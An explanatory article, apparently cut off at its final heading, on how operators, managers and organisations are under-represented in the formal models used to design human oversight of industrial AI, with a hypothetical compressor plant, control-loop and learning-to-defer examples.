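# Human Oversight of Industrial AI: Why Operators, Managers and Organisations Are Missing from System Models

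## What does it mean to keep a human in the loop of industrial AI?

Industrial AI is the use of machine learning and related methods to run, inspect and maintain factories, power stations, pipelines and other industrial facilities. The software may forecast that a motor will fail, reject a badly welded part or propose next week's production schedule. Companies usually expect a person to check such outputs before they lead to anything costly or dangerous, a practice commonly called keeping a human in the loop.

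To check an industrial AI system, an operator, the person who runs the machinery from a control room, needs the right readings, enough time and permission to act. Other people in the company decide much of that. Researchers call the people, organisation and technology that together produce the outcome a socio-technical system. Engineers design such systems largely with formal models, which are descriptions precise enough to calculate, simulate or check by rule. A formal model of a compressor will cover pressures, temperatures and wear, but it may omit the person who has to stop the compressor, or include only the assumption that somebody will.

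### What the software decides today

The OECD's *AI in manufacturing*, a chapter on European Union industry based on published research and on interviews from December 2024 to April 2025, describes predictive maintenance and quality control as mature applications. In predictive maintenance, software looks for anomalies in sensor readings and forecasts when a component will fail, but someone still has to act on the warning and repair the component in time. In quality inspection, an image classifier flags defective weld seams, castings or circuit boards on the line. In process control, the software itself adjusts injection pressure or welding temperature in near real time, which leaves little room for anyone to approve each change.

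The OECD also reports weaknesses that matter to the people doing the checking. Some failures are so rare that maintenance models have few examples to learn from, and inspection systems can have high rates of false alarms and missed defects. It lists "resistance from operators" among the barriers to process optimisation.

Newer systems also plan. *Industrial Agentic AI* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys industrial agents built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. For example, a maintenance agent combines alarms, repair records and manuals to locate a fault, draft a repair plan and schedule the work. The survey sorts agents into five levels of capability. At the lowest level, people set the objective and make the final decision. At the next, the agent completes a well-defined task by itself and needs "human intervention" when something unexpected happens, but the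 survey's definition doesn't specify who should intervene. At the top level, the agent keeps improving itself, but current industrial use is at an early stage and often relies on predefined workflows.

Official figures show how many European companies use AI, but not how many use it with machinery. Eurostat's *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026) reports that 20% of EU businesses used AI in 2025. Data.europa.eu's *Artificial intelligence in Europe*, which also uses Eurostat data, gives figures of 7.7% for 2021 and 34% for electricity and utility companies in 2025. The European Commission reported that 55.0% of large enterprises used AI in 2025, compared with 30.4% of medium-sized ones. A company counts as a user if it has at least one AI technology anywhere in the business, and text analysis is among the most common uses, so the share with AI in a control room or on a production line is presumably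 much lower.

People still seem to make most decisions. In a Eurobarometer survey of small and mid-sized firms, companies described only 2% of decisions as fully automated, and 61% said AI helps them decide, according to The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026). The survey covered customer service, staff scheduling and similar tasks, so it is weak evidence about industrial plants. The low rate of full automation also does not show how closely people check the AI's output.

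### One compressor, three people

In a hypothetical plant that compresses natural gas into a pipeline, sensors on one compressor record vibration and bearing temperature. An AI system trained on past failures uses these readings to predict new ones. At 02:40 one night, it predicts that a bearing will fail and recommends stopping the compressor. Three people have a stake in the decision whether to stop it.

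| Role | Information | Authority | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control-room operator | The recommendation, live readings, alarms from the rest of the plant | Can stop the compressor, but must phone the production manager first unless there is an emergency | Takes the blame for a wrecked machine or a needless stop |
| Maintenance planner | Repair history, spare parts, and the fact that a technician refitted the vibration sensor two days ago | Schedules the repair; cannot stop the compressor | Has to find a crew and a bearing |
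| Production manager | Delivery contracts and the cost of an hour's lost output | Writes the rule about phoning first | Bears the cost of lost output |

The operator, the planner and the manager could each be called "the human in the loop", but none has everything needed for a sound decision. The operator can issue the stop command but does not know that the sensor is suspect. The planner knows about the sensor but is asleep. The manager can waive the phone call but cannot see the vibration readings, and will hear about the problem from an operator who is already under pressure. If a design document specifies only "human review" of the recommendation, it is still unclear which of these people will review it and with what information.

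These are organisational roles, meaning positions with defined duties, authority and information. A different person may sit at the operator's desk the next night, with the same screen and the same rule about phoning.

### In the loop and on the loop

A human in the loop must approve or make each decision before it takes effect, whereas a human on the loop monitors and can intervene in a system that acts by itself. Baum and Laux (2026) point out in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that computer scientists use "human in the loop" more loosely, applying it both to an annotator who labels training examples and to a manager who could in theory overrule a hiring recommendation.

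Baum and Laux propose dropping the picture of a loop and asking what the person causes. A person's involvement is constitutive if the process cannot produce a decision without it. It is corrective if the process produces decisions by default and the person can prevent, change or override them. They compare the constitutive role to a gate and the corrective one to a switch. The older scales that rank automation by degree miss this difference. One such scale places a computer that acts if the human approves just one step below a computer that acts unless the human vetoes in time, which treats the difference as a small increase in autonomy.

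The compressor example shows why the step is large. Under a gate, the AI recommends a stop, and the machine runs until the operator gives the command. Under a switch, the AI stops the machine after sixty seconds unless the operator cancels. The screen and the operator's work look almost the same in both designs, but the outcomes differ if the operator is busy with another alarm and does nothing. Under the gate, the compressor keeps running towards a bearing failure. Under the switch, it stops, perhaps because of a badly fitted sensor, and the morning's delivery is late. The designer's choice therefore determines which mistake an absent or overloaded operator will cause.

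Corrective involvement also differs in its timing. An operator who can cancel a stop before it happens works synchronously, in Baum and Laux's terms. A planner who compares a month of recommendations with what technicians found inside the machines, and then asks for an adjustment, works asynchronously, because the correction affects only future decisions. A manager who sets the vibration level above which the software may stop the compressor on its own, and revises that level with experience, exercises anticipatory control. Sometimes only anticipatory control is possible. In Baum and Laux's example, a car's automatic emergency braking is over before a driver could correct it, but someone can adjust its sensitivity beforehand.

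Whether a plant "has a human in the loop" depends on which decision the analyst is considering, so the claim means little until someone specifies that decision. Under the gate design, the operator is in the loop for deciding whether the compressor stops, but not for deciding whether the AI issues a forecast, because the forecast appears regardless of what the operator does.

A person whose sign-off is mandatory counts as in the loop, however routine the sign-off becomes. If an operator clicks "approve" on every recommendation, the process depends on that click, but it protects nobody. Baum and Laux conclude that oversight proper is always a corrective role, held by someone whom the organisation has prepared and positioned to monitor and intervene. This is partly a matter of definition, and readers who would call a careful approver an overseer disagree mainly about the term. Under either definition,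 requiring approval does not by itself add a check.

Baum and Laux accept that one person may be both operator and overseer, and in a control room at night there may be nobody else. That person knows the process well but loses some critical distance from it, and risks automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation without checking it enough. Baum and Laux suggest placing an independent overseer at another level of the organisation, or showing the operator where an independent benchmark disagrees with their judgement.

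### What human oversight adds

Human oversight means monitoring an AI system and intervening to prevent harm. A fuller definition came out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as a "deliberate" activity by people who aim at "sufficiently mitigating risks" when an AI system does or supports a particular job. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law indicates that they should. Oversight succeeds when it makes harm less likely and less severe.

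The word "deliberate" in the definition excludes a colleague who happens to notice something odd. An organisation has to assign people to oversight and train them for it, and anyone assigned this role is an overseer, whether or not they also use the system. The definition also allows several people and organisations to share oversight. Its weak point is the word "sufficiently", since someone still has to decide how much risk may remain, and Baum and Laux concede that there is no ground truth for "safe enough".

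Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding forms of effectiveness. In a handover, people take control when the AI fails or reaches the limit of its competence. Error detection is harder because people have to notice when a system that appears to be working is wrong. Synergy requires them to overrule bad outputs and leave good ones alone, well enough that person and AI together do better than either would alone. Running the compressor by hand during a software outage is enough for a handover, but it is harder for an operator to spot that a high-confidence forecast relies on a loose sensor.

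The framework around the definition has two layers. The task layer contains the job, the AI system, any people who work with it, and the rules and structures they work under. The oversight layer contains the overseers, who have their own task, technology and organisation, and who follow a cycle of monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening. Gaube and colleagues divide this layer further into real-time oversight of single outputs, systemic oversight of patterns over time, and compliance oversight, which enforces regulations and contracts. Legal requirements for overseers, such as those in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, are a separate matter. The operator in the compressor plant belongs to both the task layer and real-time oversight. The framework can represent this because its human entities stand for roles rather than individuals.

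Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template in which a design team describes each person's abilities, authority, responsibilities and intentions. They tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics, but not on a factory. In the hiring case, writing down who decides what revealed a risk that responsibility would diffuse between the two official overseers. The trials show that the template can prompt useful questions, but they did not measure whether using it helped anyone catch more errors. Its entries are also written descriptions, such as "authority: may halt the system", so nobody can run them to see what would happen on a busy night.

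### A test for underformalised people

A person is underformalised when a design relies on them but the model includes none of their states, limits or failures that could change its result. The test is whether the model represents what the person knows, can do, is allowed to do and has time for, and how they fail, and whether changing any of these changes the result.

The items on that list have a basis in research on what makes an overseer effective. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) proposes four conditions. Overseers need causal power, which for a factory robot might mean a stop button that works. They need epistemic access, meaning enough knowledge of the situation and the possible remedies. They need self-control, the ability to decide on an action and carry it through, which is undermined by a job so dull that any normal person's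 mind would wander. Finally, they need fitting intentions, meaning they must want to reduce the risk. An operator who knows about the fault and can stop the compressor may still wait if their bonus depends on output.

A small calculation shows the difference that formalising makes. Suppose that the bearing really is failing and that the operator has *T* minutes from the recommendation until it breaks. The operator needs *q* minutes to deal with other alarms, *c* minutes to check the forecast and *a* minutes to get permission. The stop comes in time only if

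*q* + *c* + *a* < *T*.

Let *T* be 20 minutes. On a quiet night, with *q* = 1, *c* = 5 and *a* = 4, the operator stops the machine after 10 minutes. On a busy night *q* rises to 12, so the total is 21 minutes and the bearing breaks. If the manager drops the rule about phoning first, *a* falls to zero and the operator stops the machine in time on the busy night, after 17 minutes. If the operator has to wake the planner to ask about the sensor, *c* might rise to 20, and then the bearing breaks even on a quiet night. If the operator also wrongly dismisses a share *e* of true warnings, timely stops avert at most a share 1 − *e* of the failures, and none if the stop command does not work.

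All these numbers are invented, and a real model would need measured ones, but workload, information, authority and error can each change the answer. A model that contains only the line "the operator stops the compressor" omits these factors, so it gives the same answer every night.

A model can also represent a person as a number and still leave them underformalised. In *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0*, a survey with a core of 39 papers, Pereira, Ferreira and Paulo (2026) found that traditional production-planning models treat workers as standard resources with fixed service rates. These rates affect the schedule, but they stay the same throughout a shift, so the plan cannot account for fatigue.

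The test applies only where a design relies on someone. A thermodynamic model of gas flowing through the compressor doesn't need to include the operator. A safety assessment must include the operator if it relies on them to stop the machine, and if the operator has to phone the manager first, it also relies on the manager to answer.

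## Where do people appear in the models that engineers use?

The team that designs the compressor's warning system would probably draw its architecture, calculate how the control loops respond, and train software to choose which warnings need a person's attention. The operator can appear as a figure at the edge of the architecture diagram, as a signal in the control equations, or, in the software's training, as an expert with some chance of being right. These forms differ in how fully they include the limits an operator faces on a busy night.

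### The actor outside the system boundary

Engineers often describe software in the Unified Modeling Language (UML), and systems that combine software with equipment in the Systems Modeling Language (SysML). The Object Management Group (OMG), an industry standards body, publishes both. In a use case diagram, a box represents the system and contains the services it provides, such as "recommend stop". Stick figures called actors appear outside the box, with lines connecting them to the services they use.

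UML 2.5.1, as quoted in Webel's *An Actor specifies a role played by a user*, describes an actor as "a role played by a user or any other system". A control-room operator is therefore the same kind of element as the company's maintenance database. The entry *Actor* in an earlier UML 2 specification places actors "external to the subject", meaning outside the system that the diagram describes. The beta text of SysML 1.7 that Webel quotes also treats actors as part of the system's environment.

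An actor must have a name, and rules limit what it can connect to, but engineers can choose whether to describe what it does. The standards body OMG notes in *Actor should be mapped to a PartDefinition* (2024) that a UML actor could have a state machine, which is a diagram of possible states and the events that lead from one to the next. The operator's states might be "handling another alarm", "checking the forecast" and "waiting for permission". If the team gave each state a duration, it could simulate whether the stop comes in time. Without a description of what the operator does, the actor is underformalised. It is only a name and a line, and the diagram is the same whether one alarm is sounding or forty.

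The modelling languages allow engineers to include people in the system. The SysML 1.7 specification from OMG lists "human organizations" among the ways to implement a component, along with software and mechanical parts. A team could therefore draw the control room as a component, with alarms flowing in and commands flowing out. Webel recommends a workaround of this type for SysML 1, in which the actor is defined as a special kind of component so that it can appear as a part in diagrams of the system's interior.

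SysML v2, which OMG approved in July 2025 (*Object Management Group Approves Final Adoption of the SysML V2 Specification*), makes behaviour easier to describe. Wei's tutorial in *SysML v2 Series* explains that a use case can now contain steps, branches and parallel actions that software can execute. Actors are still external entities, and the model includes what the operator does and how long it takes only if the team decides to write it down.

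Military systems architects have tried adding human views, sets of descriptions that accompany the technical diagrams. The NATO Human View, from the late 2000s, covers people's tasks, roles, training, constraints and communication, and has a further component on how these change during an operation. A chart of roles alone doesn't pass the test for underformalised people, because nothing in the technical model depends on it. The component on change could pass if the team simulated it and used the results to shape the design.

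### A signal in a control loop

Control engineers want to know whether a quantity such as pressure will settle where it should. Suppose that a controller holds the compressor's outlet pressure *y* at a target *r* by adjusting the motor's speed by

*u* = *K*(*r* − *y*),

where *K* sets how strongly it reacts. The simplest way to include the operator is as the source of *r*. The equation takes a target of 60 bar as given, whether the operator chose it carefully or misread the screen. If somebody opens a bypass valve by hand, the engineer can treat the change in pressure as a disturbance, assume a largest plausible size for it, and check that the loop recovers. The calculation would be the same for a valve that had leaked. In both treatments, the person's knowledge, workload and errors are missing.

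A transfer function includes more of the person. It is a formula for how an output follows an input over time, and in the 1960s the American engineer Duane McRuer and colleagues fitted such formulas to pilots who were trying to keep a needle on target. Over the range of frequencies that matters most for stability, pilot and aircraft together behave roughly like

*ω* e^(−*τs*) / *s*,

where *ω* measures how fast the pair corrects an error, *τ* is the effective delay, including the pilot's reaction time, and *s* is the standard variable of such formulas. The loop is stable only if *ωτ* < π/2. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, *ω* can be at most about 5.2 radians per second. If the delay doubles, the limit falls to 2.6, so a tired pilot who corrects as forcefully as before can make the aircraft oscillate.

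This model passes the test because a human limit changes its result. However, it suits continuous tracking, and an operator who receives a forecast about a bearing has no continuously changing signal to track. The formula also does not account for the operator phoning the production manager.

Recent factory controllers do not necessarily include more about people. Pereira and colleagues describe one that adjusts the workflow in real time and lets a person override it, but it uses data only about machines and workpieces, so the person is again a source of commands. They also describe a system that uses a preset fatigue curve to divide tasks between a worker and a robot. This system does represent the worker, since accumulated fatigue changes who does what, although it calculates fatigue from an equation instead of measuring it.

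### An expert with no clock

Learning to defer is a branch of machine learning in which software is trained to choose, case by case, between its own answer and a human expert's. For a case *x* with correct answer *y*, the software answers *h*(*x*) and the expert answers *m*. A further component, *r*(*x*), equals 1 if the case goes to the expert and 0 if the software keeps it. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, write the standard objective as

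*L*(*h*, *r*) = E[(1 − *r*(*x*)) · 1{*h*(*x*) ≠ *y*} + *r*(*x*) · 1{*m* ≠ *y*}].

The term 1{…} equals one if the statement in the braces is true and zero otherwise, and E is the average over cases. Minimising *L* therefore means making as few errors as possible, whoever answers. The best rule is to defer when

P(*m* = *y* | *x*) ≥ max P(*y* = *k* | *x*), taken over all possible answers *k*,

or in words, when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the software's best guess.

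Suppose that, for a certain vibration pattern, the software is right 80% of the time and the operator 90%. The rule sends the case to the operator, whether it is the first warning of the shift or the fiftieth. The operator's chance of being right can vary with the kind of case, but not with the time of day or the number of earlier cases, because the formula includes neither. The objective also has no term for time spent, so an operator who needs an hour counts the same as one who needs a minute.

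Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, point out that if one expert is more accurate than the software and every colleague on all cases, the optimal rule sends that expert every case. Some learning-to-defer methods add a fixed penalty for each deferral. This reduces the number of deferrals, but the penalty does not change when fewer experts are available.

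The standard form of learning to defer does better on the test than a bare actor in a diagram, because it allows for expert error and sends the expert fewer cases as the error rate rises. It fails on workload and time. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) still excludes changes in expert behaviour and limits on availability from its setting.

### Adding capacity: DeCCaF

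Alves and colleagues, most of them at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, built a method called DeCCaF that accounts for people's limited capacity. They first train a classifier, and then a second model that estimates how likely each expert is to be right on a given case. Training this second model takes only one expert's answer per case, whereas earlier methods for teams typically required every expert's answer to every training case. The model can also use information the expert sees, such as the software's score.

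The last step assigns a batch of cases, for example one day's work. Let *A*(*i*, *a*) be 1 if option *a* handles case *i*, where an option is either an automatic answer or a particular expert. The method chooses *A* to

maximise Σ P(correct | *i*, *a*) · *A*(*i*, *a*), summed over all cases and options,

on condition that each case gets exactly one option and that expert *j* gets no more than *H*(*b*, *j*) cases in batch *b*. (Alves and colleagues also use a version in which each expert gets exactly that number.) A supervisor can lower *H* on a day when someone is ill, without retraining anything.

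In an invented example, the software is 90%, 60% and 80% likely to be right about three warnings, and the operator is 95%, 90% and 85% likely to be right about the same three. With no limit on the operator's time, all three go to the operator. If the operator has time for only one, it should be the second, where their advantage is 30 percentage points, compared with 5 for each of the others.

Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on synthetic bank-account applications, of which 1.1% were fraudulent. An alert model flagged suspicious applications, and DeCCaF divided these between a classifier and nine simulated analysts. Across six scenarios with different alert rates and error costs, it lowered the cost of mistakes by 8.4% on average compared with the baselines. The simulated analysts' errors depended on the application and the alert model's score, but not on how many cases they had already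 handled, so an analyst with a quota of 300 was as accurate on the last case as on the first.

They also trained the classifier on all cases, including those that would probably go to people. If it specialised in the cases it will keep, it would perform worst on those it has to take over when an expert is absent. Training on all cases seems a sensible precaution in a plant that runs all night with one operator.

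A daily quota does not show how long a warning waits. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, model the waiting directly. If *B*(*t*) cases are in the queue, *A*(*t*) is 1 when the system defers a new case, and the experts can finish *C*(*t*) cases before the next round, then

*B*(*t* + 1) = max{0, *B*(*t*) + *A*(*t*) − *C*(*t*)}.

Each waiting case carries a penalty, so the system defers only if the expected penalty for a software error exceeds the penalty for lengthening the queue. In a test on medical exam questions, accounting for the queue made a difference only when experts were too slow to clear each case before the next round. The same effect arises when the compressor operator spends minutes on other alarms. Saketos and colleagues allow for experts being overloaded but assume that they are always correct.

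### Adding fatigue: FALCON

Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, make the expert's accuracy depend on the work already done. Their method, FALCON, keeps a count *ρ* that rises by one whenever the expert handles a case. Accuracy first improves as the expert warms up, and then declines along the curve

*w*(*ρ*) = *b* + (*p* − *b*) / (1 + e^(*k*(*ρ* − *ρ*₀))),

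where *p* is peak accuracy, *b* is the floor, *k* is the steepness of the decline and *ρ*₀ is its midpoint. In one of their example settings, applied to a session of 200 cases, accuracy is about 98% after the expert has handled 50 cases and 72% after 100.

Each deferral makes the expert less alert for later ones, so FALCON has to plan over the whole session. Zhang and colleagues train it by reinforcement learning, rewarding every correct final answer, and set lower and upper limits on how much work goes to the expert. The trained system may handle a moderately hard case itself so that the expert is fresher for a harder one.

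On Cifar100, a set of photographs in 100 categories, FALCON scored 74.01 on a measure that averages accuracy over different divisions of labour between software and expert, compared with 71.01 for the best rival. Modelling fatigue helped more when experts tired quickly. When Zhang and colleagues varied the fatigue and trained every method on the pattern it would face, FALCON led the best rival by 0.8 points with experts who stayed accurate throughout and by 5.0 points with experts who tired rapidly.

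All the experts in these tests were simulated. Zhang and colleagues took one fatigue pattern from a study of mammogram readers, whose recall fell from 78% to 66% over 100 continuous readings, and FALCON still outperformed the methods it was compared with. But the simulations assume that every case tires the expert equally, that the expert doesn't recover within a session, and that cases the software handles itself add no load. The last assumption would be wrong in a control room, where the operator also has to watch the rest of the plant.

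Mou and colleagues estimate the expert's current reliability from the time pattern in past data and from whether the expert's recent answers were right, rather than from a preset curve. They tested this by replaying, in the original order, 200 real answers from each of three people who had labelled images. Accuracy rose by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points over standard deferral, although the sample was too small to confirm the last gain. Real answers are better evidence than simulated ones, but labelling pictures of cats and lorries is a very different task from running a compressor.

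In their approach, the system learns whether the expert was right only on cases that it defers, so it may not detect that a tired expert has recovered once it stops deferring to them. Mou and colleagues also warn that taking cases away from an unreliable expert reduces human oversight if the software is wrong, and recommend that experts keep the power to override it. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) covers the related problem of experts whose accuracy and availability both change over time.

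The table applies the test item by item to the main models.

| Model | Errors | Time or workload | Information | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use case actor | Optional | Optional | Optional | Optional |
| Command or disturbance | No | No | No | No |
| Transfer function | No | Reaction delay | No | No |
| Standard deferral | Vary by case | No | No | No |
| DeCCaF (Alves and colleagues) | Vary by case and expert | Quota per batch | Optional | No |
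| Queue model (Saketos and colleagues) | No | Queue | No | No |
| FALCON (Zhang and colleagues) | Vary with workload | Cases handled, limits on deferral | No | No |
| Drift model (Mou and colleagues) | Vary over time | Only through errors | No | No |

DeCCaF, the queue model, FALCON and the drift model all pass the test for the expert, each on different items. Changing the compressor plant's rule about phoning the manager would not affect any of them, because in these models the expert's answer takes effect as soon as it is given. None of them includes the manager or the maintenance planner. The expert is in the loop for deferred cases, but no model includes a person on the loop who monitors the cases that the software keeps.

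### How often research includes people

Industry 4.0 is the usual name for the networked, automated factory. The European Commission introduced the term Industry 5.0 in 2021, adding human well-being, resilience and sustainability to the aims of Industry 4.0. In *Defining Human-centredness*, Mattsson, Thylén and Stahre (2026) searched the Scopus database in October 2025 for "human-centred" and its variants together with either label, and got 14,452 results. They then looked for papers with a form of the word "define" within ten words of the human-centred term, and reviewed 72. Sixty of these, or 83%, gave no definition of human-centredness. Since the search favoured papers likely to contain a definition, the share without one may well be higher in the wider literature.

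A paper can model fatigue in detail without defining "human-centred", or define the term well without offering a model, so a definition, or the lack of one, does not show whether a paper models people. A survey of production models by Pereira and colleagues gives more direct evidence. In its 39 core papers, published between 2018 and 2026, they found no validated system that connects live measurements of workers to scheduling decisions and lets the workers respond. Models that include fatigue or learning mostly use fixed thresholds or population averages. The survey left out unpublished company systems, so some plants may be ahead of the literature.

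Cyber-physical systems use networked software to monitor and control physical equipment. Pereira and colleagues cite a review by Clemmensen and colleagues, who examined 60 papers on these systems and also interviewed practitioners. Organisational context was one of four recurring themes, alongside interface design, adaptive architecture and design methods. Researchers in this field therefore recognise organisations as a topic, but a paper can discuss organisational context without including it as a variable in a model.

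All three reviews selected papers that already dealt with people in some way, so their counts cannot show what share of all industrial AI research models a person. The counts do suggest that the gap persists even among researchers who are interested in workers.

In *Human in the AI Loop in Production Environments*, Emmanouilidis, Waschull and colleagues (2021) call factories socio-technical systems and list dozens of tasks that people perform for an AI system, from labelling data to choosing actions. They trained an image classifier for quality inspection using 400 product samples, half good and half bad. To show the value of human involvement, they emulated one person who labels extra images and another who directs the training towards difficult cases. The classifier improved, but because the people were emulated, the experiment could not show how a tired or hurried inspector would have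 labelled the same images. Their discussion of job design covers autonomy, variety and complexity, but explicitly excludes the characteristics of the organisation.

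## Why are people left out of these models?

A common but only partly correct explanation is that people are too adaptable and varied to describe with equations. Aircraft researchers held this view in 1930, and engineers showed its limits over the next four decades.

### Pilots in equations

In a 1930 report for the Aeronautical Research Committee, W. Crowley and Sylvia Skan wrote that the pilot's adaptability made a mathematical study of controlled flight almost impossible. Pilots would change their methods to suit each new aircraft, and there were too many possible methods to analyse. *Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior* (McRuer and Krendel, 1974) quotes this report but argues that the bigger obstacle was the lack of a theory of feedback control. The theory was ready by the early 1940s, when armies urgently needed data on weapons that worked only with a human operator. In wartime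 England, the electrical engineer Arnold Tustin measured how soldiers aimed a power-driven gun, hoping to find a roughly linear relation between the error they saw and the movement they made. By 1957 researchers had enough data to publish predictive models.

The best known is McRuer's crossover model, the source of the stability limit for tired pilots. With separate terms for the person and the machine, its formula is:

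*H*ₚ(*s*) · *H*꜀(*s*) ≈ *ω* e^(−*τs*) / *s*.

Here *H*ₚ is the person's response to an error and *H*꜀ is the machine's response to the person. The right-hand side keeps the same form for very different machines, so the person must be adjusting their response to compensate for the machine. Dividing both sides by *H*꜀ gives a prediction of how a trained person will behave, where *K* is the machine's sensitivity to the control.

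| What the control sets | *H*꜀ | Predicted *H*ₚ | The person's behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | *K* | (*ω*/*K*) e^(−*τs*) / *s* | Keeps adding to the correction while the error lasts |
| Speed | *K*/*s* | (*ω*/*K*) e^(−*τs*) | Corrects in proportion to the error |
| Acceleration | *K*/*s*² | (*ω*/*K*) *s* e^(−*τs*) | Responds to how fast the error is changing |

The adaptability that Crowley and Skan expected to defeat mathematics became the model's main prediction.

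The crossover model applies only to a narrow task in which the operator is highly trained, the machine's characteristics stay constant, the target moves unpredictably and the display shows only the current error. Mulder, Pool and colleagues (2017), in *Manual Control Cybernetics*, write that accepted, universal models exist only for this "extremely simple task", whereas most real control tasks let people see what is coming. The models also assume that a person's behaviour stays the same over time. They can predict how someone settles into working with a given machine, but not what that person does when the situation changes, and Mulder and colleagues point out that adapting to change "is often the only reason humans are kept in the control loop". The crossover model was nevertheless still the most common one, according to *Manual Control with Pursuit Displays* (Mulder, Pool and colleagues,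 2019).

### What automation left to people

Once controllers could hold a pressure or a heading by themselves, operators spent more of their time supervising and diagnosing. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argues that process plant designers who consider operators unreliable try to remove them, but still need them for the work that designers do not know how to automate. Operators can end up with "an arbitrary collection of tasks" and little support for them.

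Automation leaves operators with two general duties, monitoring it and taking over (or calling someone more experienced) when it fails. The equations for tracking describe neither. An operator who takes over a plant depends on a mental picture of what it has been doing. Bainbridge notes that manual operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build that picture. A model of takeover would need to represent what the operator knows, how long they take to find out more, and which remedies they might think of.

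Bainbridge also observes that if a decision can be fully specified, a computer can make it faster than a person. This suggests that engineers automate the tasks they can specify, so the tasks left to people tend to be the ones that nobody could specify. A formal model of the operator would need a specification of those same tasks.

For aircraft inspection, *A Work-Centered Approach for Cyber-Physical-Social System Design* (Cabour, Ledoux and Bassetto, 2021) cites defect detection rates of up to 98% for automated systems, with about 2% false alarms, while people make errors in 20% to 30% of visual inspections. But none of the automated systems in a 2019 review it cites supported the next step, deciding whether a defective part could go back into service. Inspectors made that decision by considering the defect alongside safety policies, written procedures and their own experience.

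Bainbridge supports the argument with studies of skill and attention and with examples from plants, but does not count how often designers divide work this way. The paper also gives other reasons for keeping people: automation can cost more than the product justifies, and the public may not accept a dangerous plant with nobody in charge. The selection effect does not explain the compressor plant very well, because the operator stays in the control room even though the stop command is easy to specify and automate, as the version with a sixty-second countdown shows.

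### States that are hard to measure

To check a design by simulation or mathematical proof, engineers need models of the machine, its surroundings and the person. Wang and Pinto (2023) explain in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* that engineers can model the machine because they are designing it, and the surroundings because they know the field. They call modelling the person "considerably harder".

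One reason is that a person's performance depends on states that nobody can observe directly, such as workload, trust and vigilance. Researchers have no agreed formal definition of workload. They measure it through performance, ratings or bodily signs such as heart rate, and these measures can disagree. An operator who tries harder as alarms accumulate may perform as well as before, which hides the extra load. Too little work can also make performance worse. Workloads are hard to combine. Researchers who have measured the load of checking a forecast and the load of handling an alarm will usually need new ratings to find the load of doing both at once.

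Some critics doubt that these concepts are scientific. According to Wang and Pinto, Dekker and Hollnagel argued in 2004 that workload, trust and similar ideas were "folk" models, which appeal to common sense but have little scientific basis. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 with a large body of experiments and computational models. Wang and Pinto accept that the concepts are controversial but consider them useful for engineering. That seems reasonable, since even a rough measure of workload can show that one control-room design demands more than another.

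The amount of computation required also discourages modellers from including people. A tool that proves a design safe has to check every combination of states. In a hypothetical example, a compressor model with 1,000 states and an operator model with 50 can have 50,000 combined states. Adding a planner and a manager with 50 states each raises the maximum to 125 million. This well-known problem, called state explosion, gives engineers a reason to leave out the manager even if they include the operator.

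Wang and Pinto's survey is good evidence that modelling people is difficult, but researchers have still built many models. The survey covers several dozen models of attention, workload, error and belief, mostly from aviation. Many have serious limits. Of the twelve entries in its comparison of formal models, five deal with time and only one with probability. Cognitive architectures, which simulate human thinking in general, take a lot of work to build and tend to be brittle.

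### Rare events and unwritten knowledge

Variability alone doesn't prevent modelling. Bearings differ from one another, and engineers handle this with probability distributions estimated from many bearings. They have far less data on how operators respond to rare failures. Suppose a plant gets two serious bearing warnings a year and its operators handle all 20 correctly over a decade. At the usual 95% confidence level, their true error rate could still be as high as 14%. Combining data from twenty such plants would lower that limit to about 0.7%, but only if the plants shared their records and the operators worked under comparable conditions.

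Bainbridge reports that people who had collected data on designers' errors were reluctant to publish it, partly because the figures were hard to interpret. Simulators can supply some of the missing observations of operators, but Bainbridge points out that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, and that engineers may not know how a plant would behave during a fault they have predicted but never seen.

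Operators also know things that no document contains. Cabour and colleagues cite an estimate that up to half of the knowledge used in aerospace inspection is tacit, meaning it is not in the standard procedures. The estimate covers only aerospace inspection, so it may not apply to a control room. Tacit knowledge can sometimes be documented, however. Cabour and colleagues combined fieldwork with engineering models to describe how inspectors judge turbine disks, shafts and fan blades, aiming to turn the results into software requirements.

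### What difficulty cannot explain

In the compressor plant, the rule about phoning the manager is one of the simplest facts about people to model, because it is already in writing and anyone could time the calls. Yet FALCON has a detailed curve for fatigue and nothing for authority, and the other learning-to-defer methods omit authority too. These are a small selection of models, but they suggest that researchers leave out authority mainly because they do not consider it part of their problem, rather than because it is difficult to model.

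Convention can also leave people out of these models. Wang and Pinto note that safety analysts have traditionally included the operator only as a safeguard against the machine's hazards, without considering how the operator might fail. Human reliability analysis, which estimates how often people fail at a task, is an exception.

People who study work and people who build models often have different training. Wang and Pinto warn that specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, may be unable to build models suitable for formal proof or to interpret the results. Cabour and colleagues report that fieldworkers often give designers pure description, which is hard to turn into software. For example, a fieldworker might write that inspectors "get a feel" for a part without identifying the cues that a program would need.

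Management research could in principle describe the organisation, but much of the work on AI leaves the organisation out. Engineers tend to study one person using one system, and social scientists often move straight to ethics or to AI's effects on society. Both therefore tend to miss the department that owns a budget, the manager who sets a rule and the agreement between two shifts, although these affect how a plant uses its maintenance forecasts. This is a judgement about the literature, not a count of papers, but the production study by Emmanouilidis and colleagues is consistent with it.

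### How engineering papers describe workers

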